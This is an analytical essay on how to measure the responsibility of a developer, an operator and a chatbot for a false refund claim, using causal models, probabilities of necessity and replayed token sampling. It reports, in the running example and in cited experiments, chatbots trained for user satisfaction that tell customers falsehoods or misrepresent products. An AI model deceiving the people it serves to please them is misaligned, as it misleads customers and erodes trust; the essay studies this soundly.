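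John Martin Fischer replies that Diana's plan does not change Ernie's abilities, so Ernie is as responsible as a man conceived in the usual way who does the same thing. Diana can be responsible too. The reply fits most of the formal measures, in which one party's high score does not lower another's. Diana's responsibility reduces Ernie's only under a rule that divides a fixed total.

However, Fischer's reply would not make today's chatbots responsible, because language models do not yet meet the ordinary conditions for responsibility. Plum and Ernie are adults who meet all of those conditions, and the dispute is over whether their origins still keep them from being responsible.

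### Developers' rules on instructed conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the GPT and Claude models, publish rules for how their models should behave. Both companies' rules treat what a model is told to do differently from what it does unprompted, but neither company's rules assign the model a numerical share of responsibility or blame.

OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, use "developer" to mean a company that builds an application on the model, which is the operator in the refund example. The version from OpenAI (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and required it to obey operators' instructions unless a higher-ranking rule overrode them. OpenAI later explained that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously.

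In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI asks its models to use more judgment where instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. Models should be truthful about what they know and are unsure of, and should not adopt a perspective merely because they think someone wants to hear it. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of what a model should have done than of what it believed or wanted.

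Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the current Spec separates three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or operators. An order to call every ticket refundable would be a harmful instruction. An instruction to reassure customers is harmless in itself, so in the both-needed case the false answer looks like the model's failure. But the false answer would not have occurred without the instruction, and the list has no category for a harm that needs two sources.

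The previous version distinguished misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, and Mowshowitz would have kept that distinction. It matters for blame because r is low for a chatbot that misreads the fare rules and high for one that knows them but prefers to please. The new version counts both cases as failures originating with the model. It also tells models not to get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly, which closes one way a model could pass its part in a harm to another system.

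Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution, published in January 2026, is also more explicit about responsibility. Under it, Claude should consider its own degree of responsibility when it weighs a possible harm. It should hold its uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones, and direct harm to a higher standard than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. Operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. But Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, and operators cannot override this. An instruction to reassure customers could therefore excuse a soothing tone, but not a statement about refunds that Claude knew to be false.

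None of the formal measures gives an instruction this mitigating role. In all three refund cases, the chatbot's statement has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of r. An instruction could reduce the chatbot's blameworthiness only if disobeying it had a cost. If training made that cost 30, the chatbot's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.63 at N = 100. The developer would have set that cost, just as it set the cost of disappointing a user. A published rule at least lets outsiders ask whether the model should give an operator's instructions so much weight.

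## How the choice of variables changes the scores

The degree of responsibility depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, T stands for everything in the training that left the model prone to please. The developer's engineers could describe the same training in more detail, which can change the operator's score even though it adds no information about the operator.

### Splitting the training

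Suppose the model's tendency to please people had two causes, each sufficient on its own. Its training data contained many flattering answers (D = 1), and training rewarded it for pleasing people (R = 1). In the case where either T or I is enough to produce O, replacing T with these two variables changes the equation from O = T or I to O = D or R or I.

When the data (D) and the reward (R) replace T, both must be set to 0 before the false belief depends on the instruction, so k = 2 and the operator's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The data and the reward also score 1/3 each. If the training had nine separately sufficient sources, the operator would score 1/10. The developer could likewise lower the score for T to 1/3 by splitting the instruction into two paragraphs, each sufficient.

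If the modeller instead keeps T as a summary, with T = D or R and O = T or I, the operator's score returns to 1/2, because setting T to 0 is again a single change. The data and the reward still score 1/3 each, because the false belief depends on one of them only if the other is absent and there is no instruction.

| Description of the training | Instruction | T | Data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
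| T only | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| Data or reward enough, T dropped | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Data or reward enough, T kept | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Data and reward both needed, T dropped | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row shows that splitting a variable into more detailed ones does not by itself lower the operator's score. The score falls only when each of the new variables is sufficient on its own for the outcome. The modified version of the degree of responsibility gives the same figures in every row.

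Keeping T is legitimate only if T could be changed separately from the data and the reward. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, points out that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it. The operator's score of 1/2 in the third row depends on a contingency in which the data and the reward are bad but the model is not prone to please. This contingency is possible if T describes the finished model, since the developer could have trained the tendency out afterwards. If T is only shorthand for "the data or the reward was bad", the contingency is contradictory and the operator's score returns to 1/3.

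Alechina, Halpern and Logan's score for agents counts both pieces of the training toward the developer's share. The developer controls two of the three events in the cause, so it scores 2/3 and the operator scores 1/3. When T alone represented the training, each scored 1/2. The score treats control consistently, but the companies' relative scores still depend on how finely the modeller describes the training.

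### Repeating the falsehood

Suppose the customer asks about refunds three times, the chatbot calls the ticket refundable each time, and any one of the three messages would have convinced her. With a variable for each message, B = (M1 or M2 or M3) and F. A single variable for the whole statement scored 1, but each message scores only 1/3, because the other two must change before the belief depends on it. With ten messages, each would score 1/10. The companies' scores stay the same because the same training and instruction produced every message.

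Chockler and Halpern treat low scores like these as a sign of fault tolerance when the outcome is a program that works. A customer's false belief that rests on three messages is also fault-tolerant, because the customer still holds it if a filter blocks two of them, but that is hardly a reason to judge each message less harshly.

Blameworthiness gives an even worse result if we judge each message as a separate action. If the other two messages were certain to be sent anyway, leaving one out would not have lowered the probability of the false belief, so each message scores 0. The score for agents avoids this problem because the AI controls all three events in the cause and scores 3/3.

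The scores also depend on whether one message affects the next. A chatbot uses the earlier conversation to write each reply, so it may repeat a false answer only because it has already given it. In that case, M2 = M1 and M3 = M2, and a correct first answer would have spared the customer. The first message then scores 1, while the later two each score 1/2 under the original definition and 0 under the modified one. An investigator would therefore need to find out what the chatbot would have said second if its first answer had been correct.

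### The customer's check and other omissions

The customer could have read the fare rules. Let C = 1 mean that she did not, and suppose that reading them would have corrected her, so B = O and C and F. Setting C to 0 prevents the false belief without any other change, so her omission scores 1. In the both-needed case, the training, the instruction and the statement also score 1. In the either-enough case, her score is twice that of either company's contribution, because each company's conduct lowers the other's score but not hers.

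Adding C doesn't lower anyone else's score, but a table that gives the misled customer a score of 1 and the companies 1/2 is likely to mislead anyone who reads the scores as shares.

The companies' own omissions raise the same problem. Suppose the developer skipped an evaluation that would have led it to fix the tendency, and the operator left out a warning beside the chat window that would have sent the customer to the fare rules. In the both-needed case, each omission scores 1 if the model includes a variable for it and nothing if it doesn't. The list of possible omissions has no natural end, since a consumer agency could also have tested the chatbot and a friend could have warned the customer.

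Halpern discusses a hospital with 100 doctors, based on an example by Ned Hall. One doctor is assigned to a patient but forgets to treat him, and the patient is still sick the next day. If the model has no variables for the other 99 doctors, their failure to treat him is part of the background. If those variables are added, all 100 omissions are causes, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 because treatment by any one doctor would have cured him. By contrast, when three people each do something sufficient for harm, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/3.

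### Dividing the deployed system

The AI also has several parts. A chatbot usually consists of a language model, a retrieval component that looks up documents, and software that passes text between them and the customer. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) divides such a system into the language model, a coordinating wrapper and the tools it uses. The paper uses promise theory, which treats each component as an independent agent that can make promises only about its own behaviour. Each component is responsible for what it accepts from the others. Even if the language model gives a bad reply, the wrapper chooses whether to act on it, and the wrapper's owner is ultimately responsible for the wrapper.

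This would stop the operator from blaming the model for a sentence that the operator's own software displayed unchecked. But Burgess also gives the end user final responsibility for deciding to use the service. In the refund example, that puts a heavy burden on the person who knows least about how the chatbot works.

Suppose a structural causal model uses three variables for the AI instead of one, for whether the retrieval component fetched the fare rules, whether the language model wrote the false sentence, and whether the software displayed it without a check. If all three components failed, and any one of them working properly would have prevented the false statement, each scores 1, so the AI has three entries in the table instead of one. The scores for the training and the instruction do not change, provided each could still affect the outcome only through that chain.

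### Criteria for suitable variables

Halpern and Pearl admitted they had no general theory of how to choose variables. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later proposed some criteria in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011).

One criterion for choosing variables is that different variables should not describe logically related events. If Martha says "hello" loudly, a model should not have one variable for her saying "hello" and another for her saying it loudly, since she can't do the second without the first. This criterion rules out an easy repair of the repetition example, which is to keep O, meaning that the chatbot called the ticket refundable at least once, alongside the three messages, so that O would still score 1. O and the messages are logically related, because O can't be 0 if one of the messages is 1. The modeller has to choose between O and the separate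 messages, and either choice satisfies the criterion. The criterion also allows separate variables for data and reward, and a variable for the customer's check.

A model should also not count an event as a cause of a variable if the variable's values make sense only when that event has happened. For example, a model of why Jones died just before his 80th birthday should not count his birth as a cause, because neither dying then nor surviving makes sense for someone who was never born. If the two values of B are a false belief about the ticket and a correct one, B presupposes that the customer visited the website, so her visit gets no score. B does not presuppose her failure to read the rules, because both values make sense whether or not she reads them.

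The criterion about the range of values has a larger effect. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers always obey the higher rank. A model in which each officer either orders a march or says nothing cannot represent this rule, so each officer's variable needs a third value for a conflicting order. The operator's instruction may also need a third value, because the operator could have told the chatbot to quote the fare rules word for word (I = 2) instead of telling it to reassure customers (I = 1) or giving no instruction (I = 0).

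Suppose such an instruction would have overridden the trained tendency. In the either-enough case, changing I from 1 to 2 would then have prevented the false belief with no other change, so the operator's score rises from 1/2 to 1. The training's score stays at 1/2. The third value seems to belong in the model if the operator could easily have written that instruction, but the operator's score then depends on an alternative that the original description did not mention.

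### Conditions on adding detail

Halpern's 2014 paper proposes a condition for adding variables without changing the story. A detailed model is a conservative extension of a coarse one if it keeps all the old variables and gives them the same values under any intervention on them. Suppose a modeller adds to the either-enough model an outdated web page that would alone have made the chatbot call the ticket refundable. Removing both the training's tendency and the instruction then no longer prevents the harm to the customer, so the new model describes different facts and is not a conservative extension of the old one.

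The condition prevents the operator's score from falling to 1/3, because the modeller has to keep T when adding data and reward. For the repeated messages, it would require keeping O, which the criterion about logically related variables forbids. It doesn't affect the customer's score. The original model assumed that she did not check, so turning that assumption into a variable is a conservative extension, and she scores 1.

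A conservative extension can still change the old scores. The override model is a conservative extension of the either-enough model, yet the developer's score falls from 1/2 to 0. An extension can even turn an irrelevant event into a cause. Suppose the chat window has a dark background, and we add a variable for a remote possibility, a faulty screen that shows text only on dark backgrounds. If the screen were faulty, the user could not have read the answer on a light background, so in that contingency her false belief depends on the dark one. The background therefore scores 1/2, the same as the developer in the either-enough model. Halpern proves that, under the 2005 version of the definition, a suitable series of such additions can keep switching an event between cause and non-cause forever.

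A looser definition of abstraction lets the detailed model drop old variables, as long as we can translate between the two models. Here T = 0 translates as "D and R are both 0", and T = 1 as any other combination. Intervening on T and I in the coarse model then gives the same result as making the translated changes in the detailed one. The coarse model is therefore a faithful abstraction under this definition, but the operator still scores 1/2 in one model and 1/3 in the other. The translation preserves the result of each intervention but not the number of variables it changes, which the degree of responsibility counts. The three messages and the customer's check pass the same test, so requiring this kind of abstraction doesn't prevent any of the shifts in scores.

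### Normality

Halpern's normality ranking deals with the freak screen fault directly, because it excludes contingencies less normal than what happened. Halpern proves that if a single event is not a cause, no conservative extension can make it one, provided it would be abnormal for the new variables to depart from the values their equations give them. He admits this is a strong assumption but thinks it is often reasonable, because the variables nobody mentions usually have the values everyone expects.

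Normality also explains why the unassigned doctors are not causes. It is more normal for Billy's assigned doctor to treat him than for him to go untreated, which is in turn more normal than another doctor stepping in. Similarly, the developer's skipped evaluation counts as a cause if the developer was responsible for testing, but the consumer agency's inaction does not.

People may disagree about what is normal, however. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013), a homeowner's flowers die in hot weather while she is away and her neighbour doesn't water them. Philosophers who agree on all the counterfactuals still disagree about whether the neighbour's inaction was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent both opinions by giving the same equations different normality rankings, but they leave open which ranking is right.

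The customer's score depends on which kind of norm we use. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish what usually happens from what morality, institutional policy or proper functioning requires. They cite an experiment in which a department let administrative assistants take pens but forbade professors to. People were more likely to say that the professor caused the resulting problem by taking a pen than that the assistant did. Few customers check a chatbot's answer against the fare rules, so if we go by what usually happens, the contingency in which she checks is less normal than what actually happened, and her score drops to 0. If customers ought to read terms before they book, her score stays at 1.

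A graded version avoids some of this all-or-nothing choice by comparing causes by how normal their best contingency is. Halpern applies it to Jonathan Livengood's example of Jack and Jill, who both stay at home while the Republican wins easily. Jack would normally have voted Republican and Jill Democrat. A Democratic vote would have been more normal for Jill than for Jack, so her staying at home is a better cause of the result. Similarly, a customer's failure to check would be a better cause of her false belief if she nearly always reads the rules than if she never does. This seems an odd guide to blame, since it counts a careful person's good habits against her.

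Considering normality does not correct the other two shifts. Three true messages would have been at least as normal as three false ones, so each false message still scores 1/3. If the data, the reward and the instruction were all improper, removing them makes the situation more normal, and the operator still scores 1/3 when T is missing. Considering normality could even undo the repair that kept T, if the modeller treats an AI without the tendency as abnormal after such training. Halpern's conditions prevent this by requiring that contingencies defined by the old variables keep their normality ranking relative to what actually happened.

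### Weights

Weights address the splitting problem more directly. Suppose the instruction has a weight of 1, and T, which also had a weight of 1, is split into the data and the reward, with a weight of 1/2 each. In Chockler and Halpern's weighted formula, the operator's score is 1/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1/2, and the data and the reward get 1/4 each. The operator's score stays the same however many pieces the training has, as long as their weights add up to 1. Someone has to choose the weights, but requiring the pieces' weights to add up to T's weight is at least a principled restriction.

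The formula doesn't stop repetition from lowering each message's score. If each message has a weight of 1/3, its score is (1/3)/(2/3 + 1/3), which is 1/3 again. Halpern mentions a variant that ignores the event's own weight and gives a score of 1/(1 + w), where w is the total weight of the other variables that must change. Each message then gets 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6, and the score stays above 1/2 no matter how often the chatbot repeats itself. The operator still gets 1/2 under this variant when the training is split. Neither formula changes the customer's score, since no other variable has to change for her omission to be decisive.

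### Is dependence on the model a virtue?

Halpern calls the scores' dependence on the choice of variables "a feature of the definition", because it turns arguments about causes into arguments about which model better describes the world. He and Hitchcock give the example of a traffic accident, which an engineer might attribute to bad road design, a sociologist to the pub near the highway and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable given that person's choice of variables. Once someone has chosen the variables, the effects of interventions are a matter of fact that others can check.

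In a simplified version of one of Hall's examples, A determines B and, separately, D determines E. If we replace A with a variable for whether A and D have the same value, D becomes a cause of B. Hall called this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that the new variables fit a different story. Suppose a pollster learns from David that Edward is a Democrat, and from Xavier that Betty and Edward have the same preference. The pollster then records Betty as a Democrat, and David's report is one of the causes of that record.

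This is a good defence when different variables describe different processes. Two experts who disagree about whether the refund example is an either-enough case or an override case disagree about how the chatbot works, and they can use their models to work out what to look for. But experts can agree about the data, the reward, the instruction and every possible intervention, and still give the operator different scores, 1/2 and 1/3. They have no fact left to investigate, only a choice about whether to count the training as one variable or two. Making that choice explicit is useful, but it doesn't show that either score is correct.

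Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a lawyer should be able to object to a model if its verdict keeps changing as one adds variables, and that a verdict that stops changing is a strong reason to accept the model. The verdict that the instruction was a cause does well on this test because it holds under every description of the training above, but the operator's degree of responsibility does badly because it keeps falling as one lists more sufficient sources. A court or auditor that still wanted to use the number should fix the variables before anyone calculates the scores, and should ask each company to justify any split that lowers its own score.

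## Measuring what training and instructions each contributed

After a court has fixed the variables, it still needs the equations. The refund example stipulates whether the training and the instruction were both needed, but for a real language model, an investigator has to infer this from experiments. Randomness makes the inference harder, because a chatbot with the same training and instruction answers falsely in some conversations and truthfully in others. Experiments therefore measure how often it answers falsely, whereas the customer's complaint is about one answer.

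### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose an investigator tests two versions of the model, one with the trained tendency to please and one without it, and runs each with and without the operator's instruction. The investigator assigns refund questions to the four combinations at random and counts how often the chatbot calls a non-refundable ticket refundable. The false-statement rates are:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
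|---|---|---|
| No trained tendency | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Trained tendency | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Together, the training and the instruction raise the rate by 0.50. The Shapley value, used earlier to divide a group's blame, can also be used to divide this rise. The training adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.225. The instruction adds 0.35 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its share is 0.275.

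The two contributions add 0.30 and 0.35 alone, but only 0.50 together, which would make sense if either was often enough by itself. If both were always needed, neither would add anything alone.

The operator's half of the experiment is easy, since anyone who can edit the system prompt can delete a sentence from it. The developer's half requires a second model. The obvious candidate is a version saved before training on human ratings, but it would differ from the released model in much more than its tendency to please users. The measured effect of T would then include the effects of all those other differences.

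### The probability of necessity

The shares of 0.225 and 0.275 are averages over many conversations. In a dispute about one customer, the operator would ask whether the chatbot would have made this false statement anyway. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, originally from 2000) defines the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without an event, given that both did occur. PN is therefore the probability that the event passes the but-for test.

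Let p₁ be the rate of false statements with a contribution and p₀ the rate without it. If the investigator assigned the contribution at random, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

Counting conversations shows where these bounds come from. Suppose we knew what the chatbot would say, with and without the instruction, in each of 100 conversations where the trained tendency is present. Its answer is false in 60 of them with the instruction and in 40 without it. Let a be the number of conversations in which the answer is false either way, so that the instruction makes the difference in 60 − a of the 60 false answers. Since only 40 answers are false without the instruction, a is at most 40. It could be as low as 0, if those 40 are exactly the conversations in which the chatbot tells the truth with the instruction. Between 20 and 60 of the 60 false answers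 therefore depend on the instruction, so its PN is between 1/3 and 1.

For the training, we compare the 60 false answers with the 45 that the instruction produces without the trained tendency. The number of answers that are false in both cases, a, is at most 45 and at least 5, because 60 and 45 add up to 5 more than 100. So between 15 and 55 of the 60 false answers depend on the training, and its probability of necessity (PN) is between 0.25 and about 0.92.

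These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the rates which company's contribution was more likely to be decisive for this customer. The PN could be 1/3 for the instruction and 0.92 for the training, or 1 for the instruction and 0.25 for the training. But the rate without either contribution is 0.10, so the chance that removing both would have prevented the false statement is at least 0.83.

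Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an event to more than double the risk of harm. Any event that does so is guaranteed a PN above 1/2, but an event that raises the risk less can also have one. The instruction multiplies the risk by only 1.5, so it would fail the courts' test even if all the false statements depended on it.

### Why more trials do not help

Each conversation shows only one of the two answers we want to compare, so a million more would make the estimates of 0.60 and 0.40 more precise but would not determine a. Tian and Pearl's bounds are sharp, meaning that for every value in the range, some causal model has that value and fits the rates exactly, so narrowing the range requires a different kind of information.

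One kind is a measured difference between conversations. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds from such measurements. Suppose half of the customers ask a leading question ("I can get my money back, right?") and the other half ask an open one. With the trained tendency present, the rates might be:

| Question | With instruction | Without instruction | PN of the instruction |
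|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.83 to 1 |
| All customers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

The overall rates are the same as before, but the upper bound for all customers falls from 1 to 0.46. If we also know that this customer asked an open question, the instruction was very probably necessary.

Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but an investigator can run this customer's exact conversation thousands of times with and without the instruction. That removes every difference between customers and leaves only the randomness in the model's choice of words. If the operator had switched that randomness off, each rate would be 0 or 1 and the upper and lower bounds would be equal.

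*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how the variables are connected can rule out some of the models that fit the rates.

Records of people's own choices are another source of evidence. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, a drug's manufacturer points to a randomised trial in which 16 of every 1,000 people who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. Outside the trial, half of the people chose the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died. If nobody took the drug, 14 of every 1,000 people would die. Non-users are half of the population, so their deaths account for all 14. None of the users who died would have died without the drug, so its PN is 1, although the trial alone seemed to show a small effect. Records from real deployments, where operators choose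 their own instructions, could add to the two-by-two experiment in the same way.

### Assuming that nothing prevents a falsehood

Tian and Pearl also consider the assumption that the event never prevents the outcome. In the refund example, this means the instruction never makes the chatbot tell the truth in a conversation where it would otherwise have spoken falsely. All 40 conversations that are false without the instruction are then also false with it, so a is 40 and the instruction's PN is exactly 1/3. The same assumption about the training gives the training a PN of exactly 0.25. In both cases the range shrinks to its lower end, the value most favourable to the company concerned.

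If we treat the random draws behind each conversation as part of its context, each conversation has its own equation for O. Under the assumption, the four rates then also limit how many conversations can fall under each of the three cases.

| What the false statement requires | Conversations per 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (false whatever the companies do) | 10 |
| The training only | 0 to 15 |
| The instruction only | 5 to 20 |
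| Either one (either-enough or override) | 15 to 30 |
| Both | 0 to 15 |
| True whatever the companies do | 40 |

The separate effects of 30 and 35 add up to 15 more than the joint effect of 50, so at least 15 conversations must be of the either-enough or override type. A mixture like this seems more realistic than one equation that describes the chatbot in every conversation.

The table also shows why the Shapley shares are exact while the PN isn't. Shapley averaging splits a conversation equally between the companies whether both contributions were needed or either was enough, so it gives 0.225 and 0.275 for any mixture of the two cases that fits the rates. However, this means it ignores the distinction between these cases, which the degree of responsibility was designed to capture.

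The assumption that an instruction never prevents a falsehood is questionable. An instruction to reassure customers, for example, might lead the chatbot to explain the fare rules at greater length and so get them right. The investigator can reject the assumption if some group of customers gets fewer false answers with the instruction than without it, but the absence of such a group would not prove the assumption true.

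### Replaying the same random draws

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every possible token a probability, and a sampler draws one at random. Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, treat the sampler as an equation whose inputs are these probabilities and some random numbers. To see what the model would have written under another prompt, they change the prompt and run the model again with the same random numbers. They save the state of the random number generator at each step, because starting from the same seed isn't enough when the new input has a different length.

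Replay gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the sampler. If a chatbot settles the refund question with one token, using a random number between 0 and 1, it might answer falsely with the instruction when the number is at most 0.6, and without the instruction when it is at most 0.4. Removing the instruction would then change a false answer only when the number is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the PN would be 1/3. Another sampler could answer falsely without the instruction when the number is above 0.6. The rates would still be 0.60 and 0.40, but removing the instruction would change every false answer, so the PN would be 1.

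Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-Max sampler, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This sampler rules out the second kind of behaviour for any single token. If the model chose "A" when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, a replay in which A's probability rises to 0.7 will choose A again. This property is called counterfactual stability. For a one-token answer, it gives the lower bounds of 1/3 for the instruction and 0.25 for the training.

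Longer answers are less predictable, because one changed token alters the probabilities of all the later ones. When Chatzi and colleagues changed the name of a ship's captain from Lyra to Maeve, the replayed story began in the same way but had a happy ending instead of a sad one. An instruction may therefore still prevent a false answer even when there is stability for each token. Chatzi and colleagues also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, and the replayed text was on average closer to the original than newly sampled text. With another standard sampler, it was still closer, but by a smaller margin.

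*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, a 2025 paper, points out that this kind of replay always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. In the one-token example without the instruction, the false answer recurs with probability 2/3 under replay, but only 0.40 with a new draw. Replay therefore makes the contribution the investigator removes appear to matter less, which favours the company that made it.

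Two chatbots could have identical probabilities at every step and differ only in their samplers. It would be strange if an operator's responsibility depended on which one it installed, even though one could defend this result by saying that the sampler is real software. If the chatbot used Gumbel-Max and someone kept the random numbers, replay does show what that program would have written.

Often nobody has kept the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer them from the text. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same text, so the investigator gets a probability instead of a definite answer. The method allows changes inside the network as well as to the prompt.

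### Models without deterministic equations

Another approach drops the assumption that hidden factors determine every answer. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024), a variable's causes can leave more than one value possible. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) applies a probabilistic version to PN. A variable keeps its actual value unless its causes change, in which case a new value is drawn from its probability distribution given the new causes.

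The false statement was made with both the training and the instruction present. If the instruction is removed and a new answer is drawn, that answer has a 0.40 chance of being false. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore 0.60 for the instruction and, by the same reasoning, 0.55 for the training.

These figures assume that the model is causally complete, that is, it includes every cause of the answer and any remaining variation is pure chance. A model that leaves out how customers phrase their questions is incomplete, and adding the leading and open questions from the earlier example lowers the instruction's PN from 0.60 to 0.425. The sampler's random numbers are also hard to count as pure chance, because they come from a program that someone could record and rerun. Treating them as chance may be sensible, but it is a judgment that they don't matter for responsibility rather than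 a fact about how the chatbot works.

If there may be unknown hidden causes, Watson and Beckers prove that the original bounds apply again. They then assume a weaker form of no-prevention, in which the instruction may prevent a falsehood by luck but never lowers the *chance* of one in any hidden condition.

| Assumption | PN of the instruction | PN of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment only | 1/3 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.92 |
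| Never lowers the chance of a falsehood | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.25 to 0.60 |
| Never prevents a falsehood | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Replay of a one-token answer | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Causally complete, with new draws | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The last row implies, oddly, that an instruction that raised the rate only from 0.59 to 0.60 would have a PN of 0.41, almost entirely because a new draw might have come out differently. Watson and Beckers notice a similar effect when they calculate the probability that a medical treatment harms a patient, and suggest using the figure for an ineffective treatment as a baseline. With such a baseline, the instruction in this example would have almost no effect, which seems right.

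Researchers also disagree about how to determine what would have happened in nondeterministic models. Barbero objects in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) that Beckers's account loses the predictive power of causal statements. Beckers also defines actual causes for nondeterministic models in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), but leaves the extension to probabilities for later work. A degree of responsibility that allows for pure chance would need that extension.

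In the refund example, the lower bound seems the fairest single figure to use when assigning blame to a company, if the investigator calculates it by rerunning the customer's own conversation. It doesn't depend on the sampler or on a theory of chance, and it is close to 0 when an instruction made almost no difference.

### Experiments on real models

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Each model played a customer service chatbot for an online shop, in 1,200 scenarios with three versions each. The customer wanted a certain feature. Depending on the version, the chatbot's private information listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or had no entry for the feature. The prompt told the chatbot to help customers choose and did not tell it to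 mislead them. Another language model then judged the chatbot's claims.

| Model | Product's feature | Claimed it before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3-8b | unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama-2-7b | absent | 18.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | unknown | 22.3% | 79.1% |

By Tian and Pearl's formula, at least 83% of the trained Llama-3-8b's false claims about absent features would not have occurred without the training. The shop's prompt was therefore rarely enough by itself, which rules out, for most of these claims, the case where either the training or the prompt would have been enough alone. The results fit equally well with both being needed or with the training alone being enough, because Liang and colleagues did not test the trained model without the prompt.

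A separate experiment varied the instructions, mostly on other models, using 2,400 scenarios and 100 assistant roles. When the prompt asked an assistant to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, the reported increase in unverified claims was 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An unverified claim isn't necessarily false, so these figures can't fill the empty cells of the first experiment. They do suggest that a conflict of interest in the prompt still affects models that are already trained, which it wouldn't do in a pure either-enough case.

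In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. One method trained the model on the winning pitches, and another also trained it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check pitches for 1,024 new products against the product descriptions. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen with the first method, and from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama with the second.

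This is a test of training without a harmful instruction. In the either-enough case, the training alone would have produced many falsehoods, but here it added only about five misleading pitches per thousand for Qwen and three for Llama. That is closer to the both-needed case, although only a test with a harmful instruction could show whether training and instruction together would produce many more. The rates are also so low that the bounds on the training's PN, 0.36 to 1 for Qwen and 0.12 to 1 for Llama, reveal little about any one pitch.

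El and Zou's other results are evidence against the assumption that training never prevents a falsehood. When they trained the models to write popular social media posts about news stories, the second method raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% but lowered Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. The training must have prevented some of Llama's false posts.

The missing comparison would not be hard to run. Someone with both versions of the shopping model could collect real data for the two-by-two experiment by testing each version with a neutral prompt and with one with instructions to reassure customers, using the same scenarios and judge throughout.

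### Looking inside the model

Even that experiment could not distinguish the override case from the either-enough case, because the two differ only in the path that leads to the false statement. The developer's degree of responsibility depends on which case it is, and finding out requires tracing that path.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a network, could in principle distinguish the either-enough case from the override case. An investigator would have to find one internal signal that carries the instruction's influence (OI) and another that carries the trained tendency's influence (OT). In the either-enough case, both signals are active when the chatbot makes the false statement. In the override case, the trained tendency's signal is inactive while the instruction is present and becomes active when someone removes the instruction.

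A signal can be active without affecting the answer, so the investigator should also intervene. They can block the instruction's signal while holding the trained tendency's signal at its level in the original conversation. The false statement will remain if either signal was enough to produce it, and disappear if the instruction had overridden the tendency. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition uses the same test. The investigator could also infer the random numbers behind the original answer and reuse them, as in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, so that a change in the answer would not merely reflect a new draw.

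A harder problem is that the two signals may not exist separately. Training shapes how a network processes every instruction, so a tendency to please might partly consist of giving too much weight to a phrase such as "reassure customers". There would then be no separate OT for the instruction to override, and the override model would be wrong for that chatbot. The instruction could also weaken the tendency's influence without eliminating it. An investigator who found two clearly separate signals would have good evidence for one case or the other, but one who found none should not assume the override case just because it clears the developer.

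## How people divide blame among user, developer and AI

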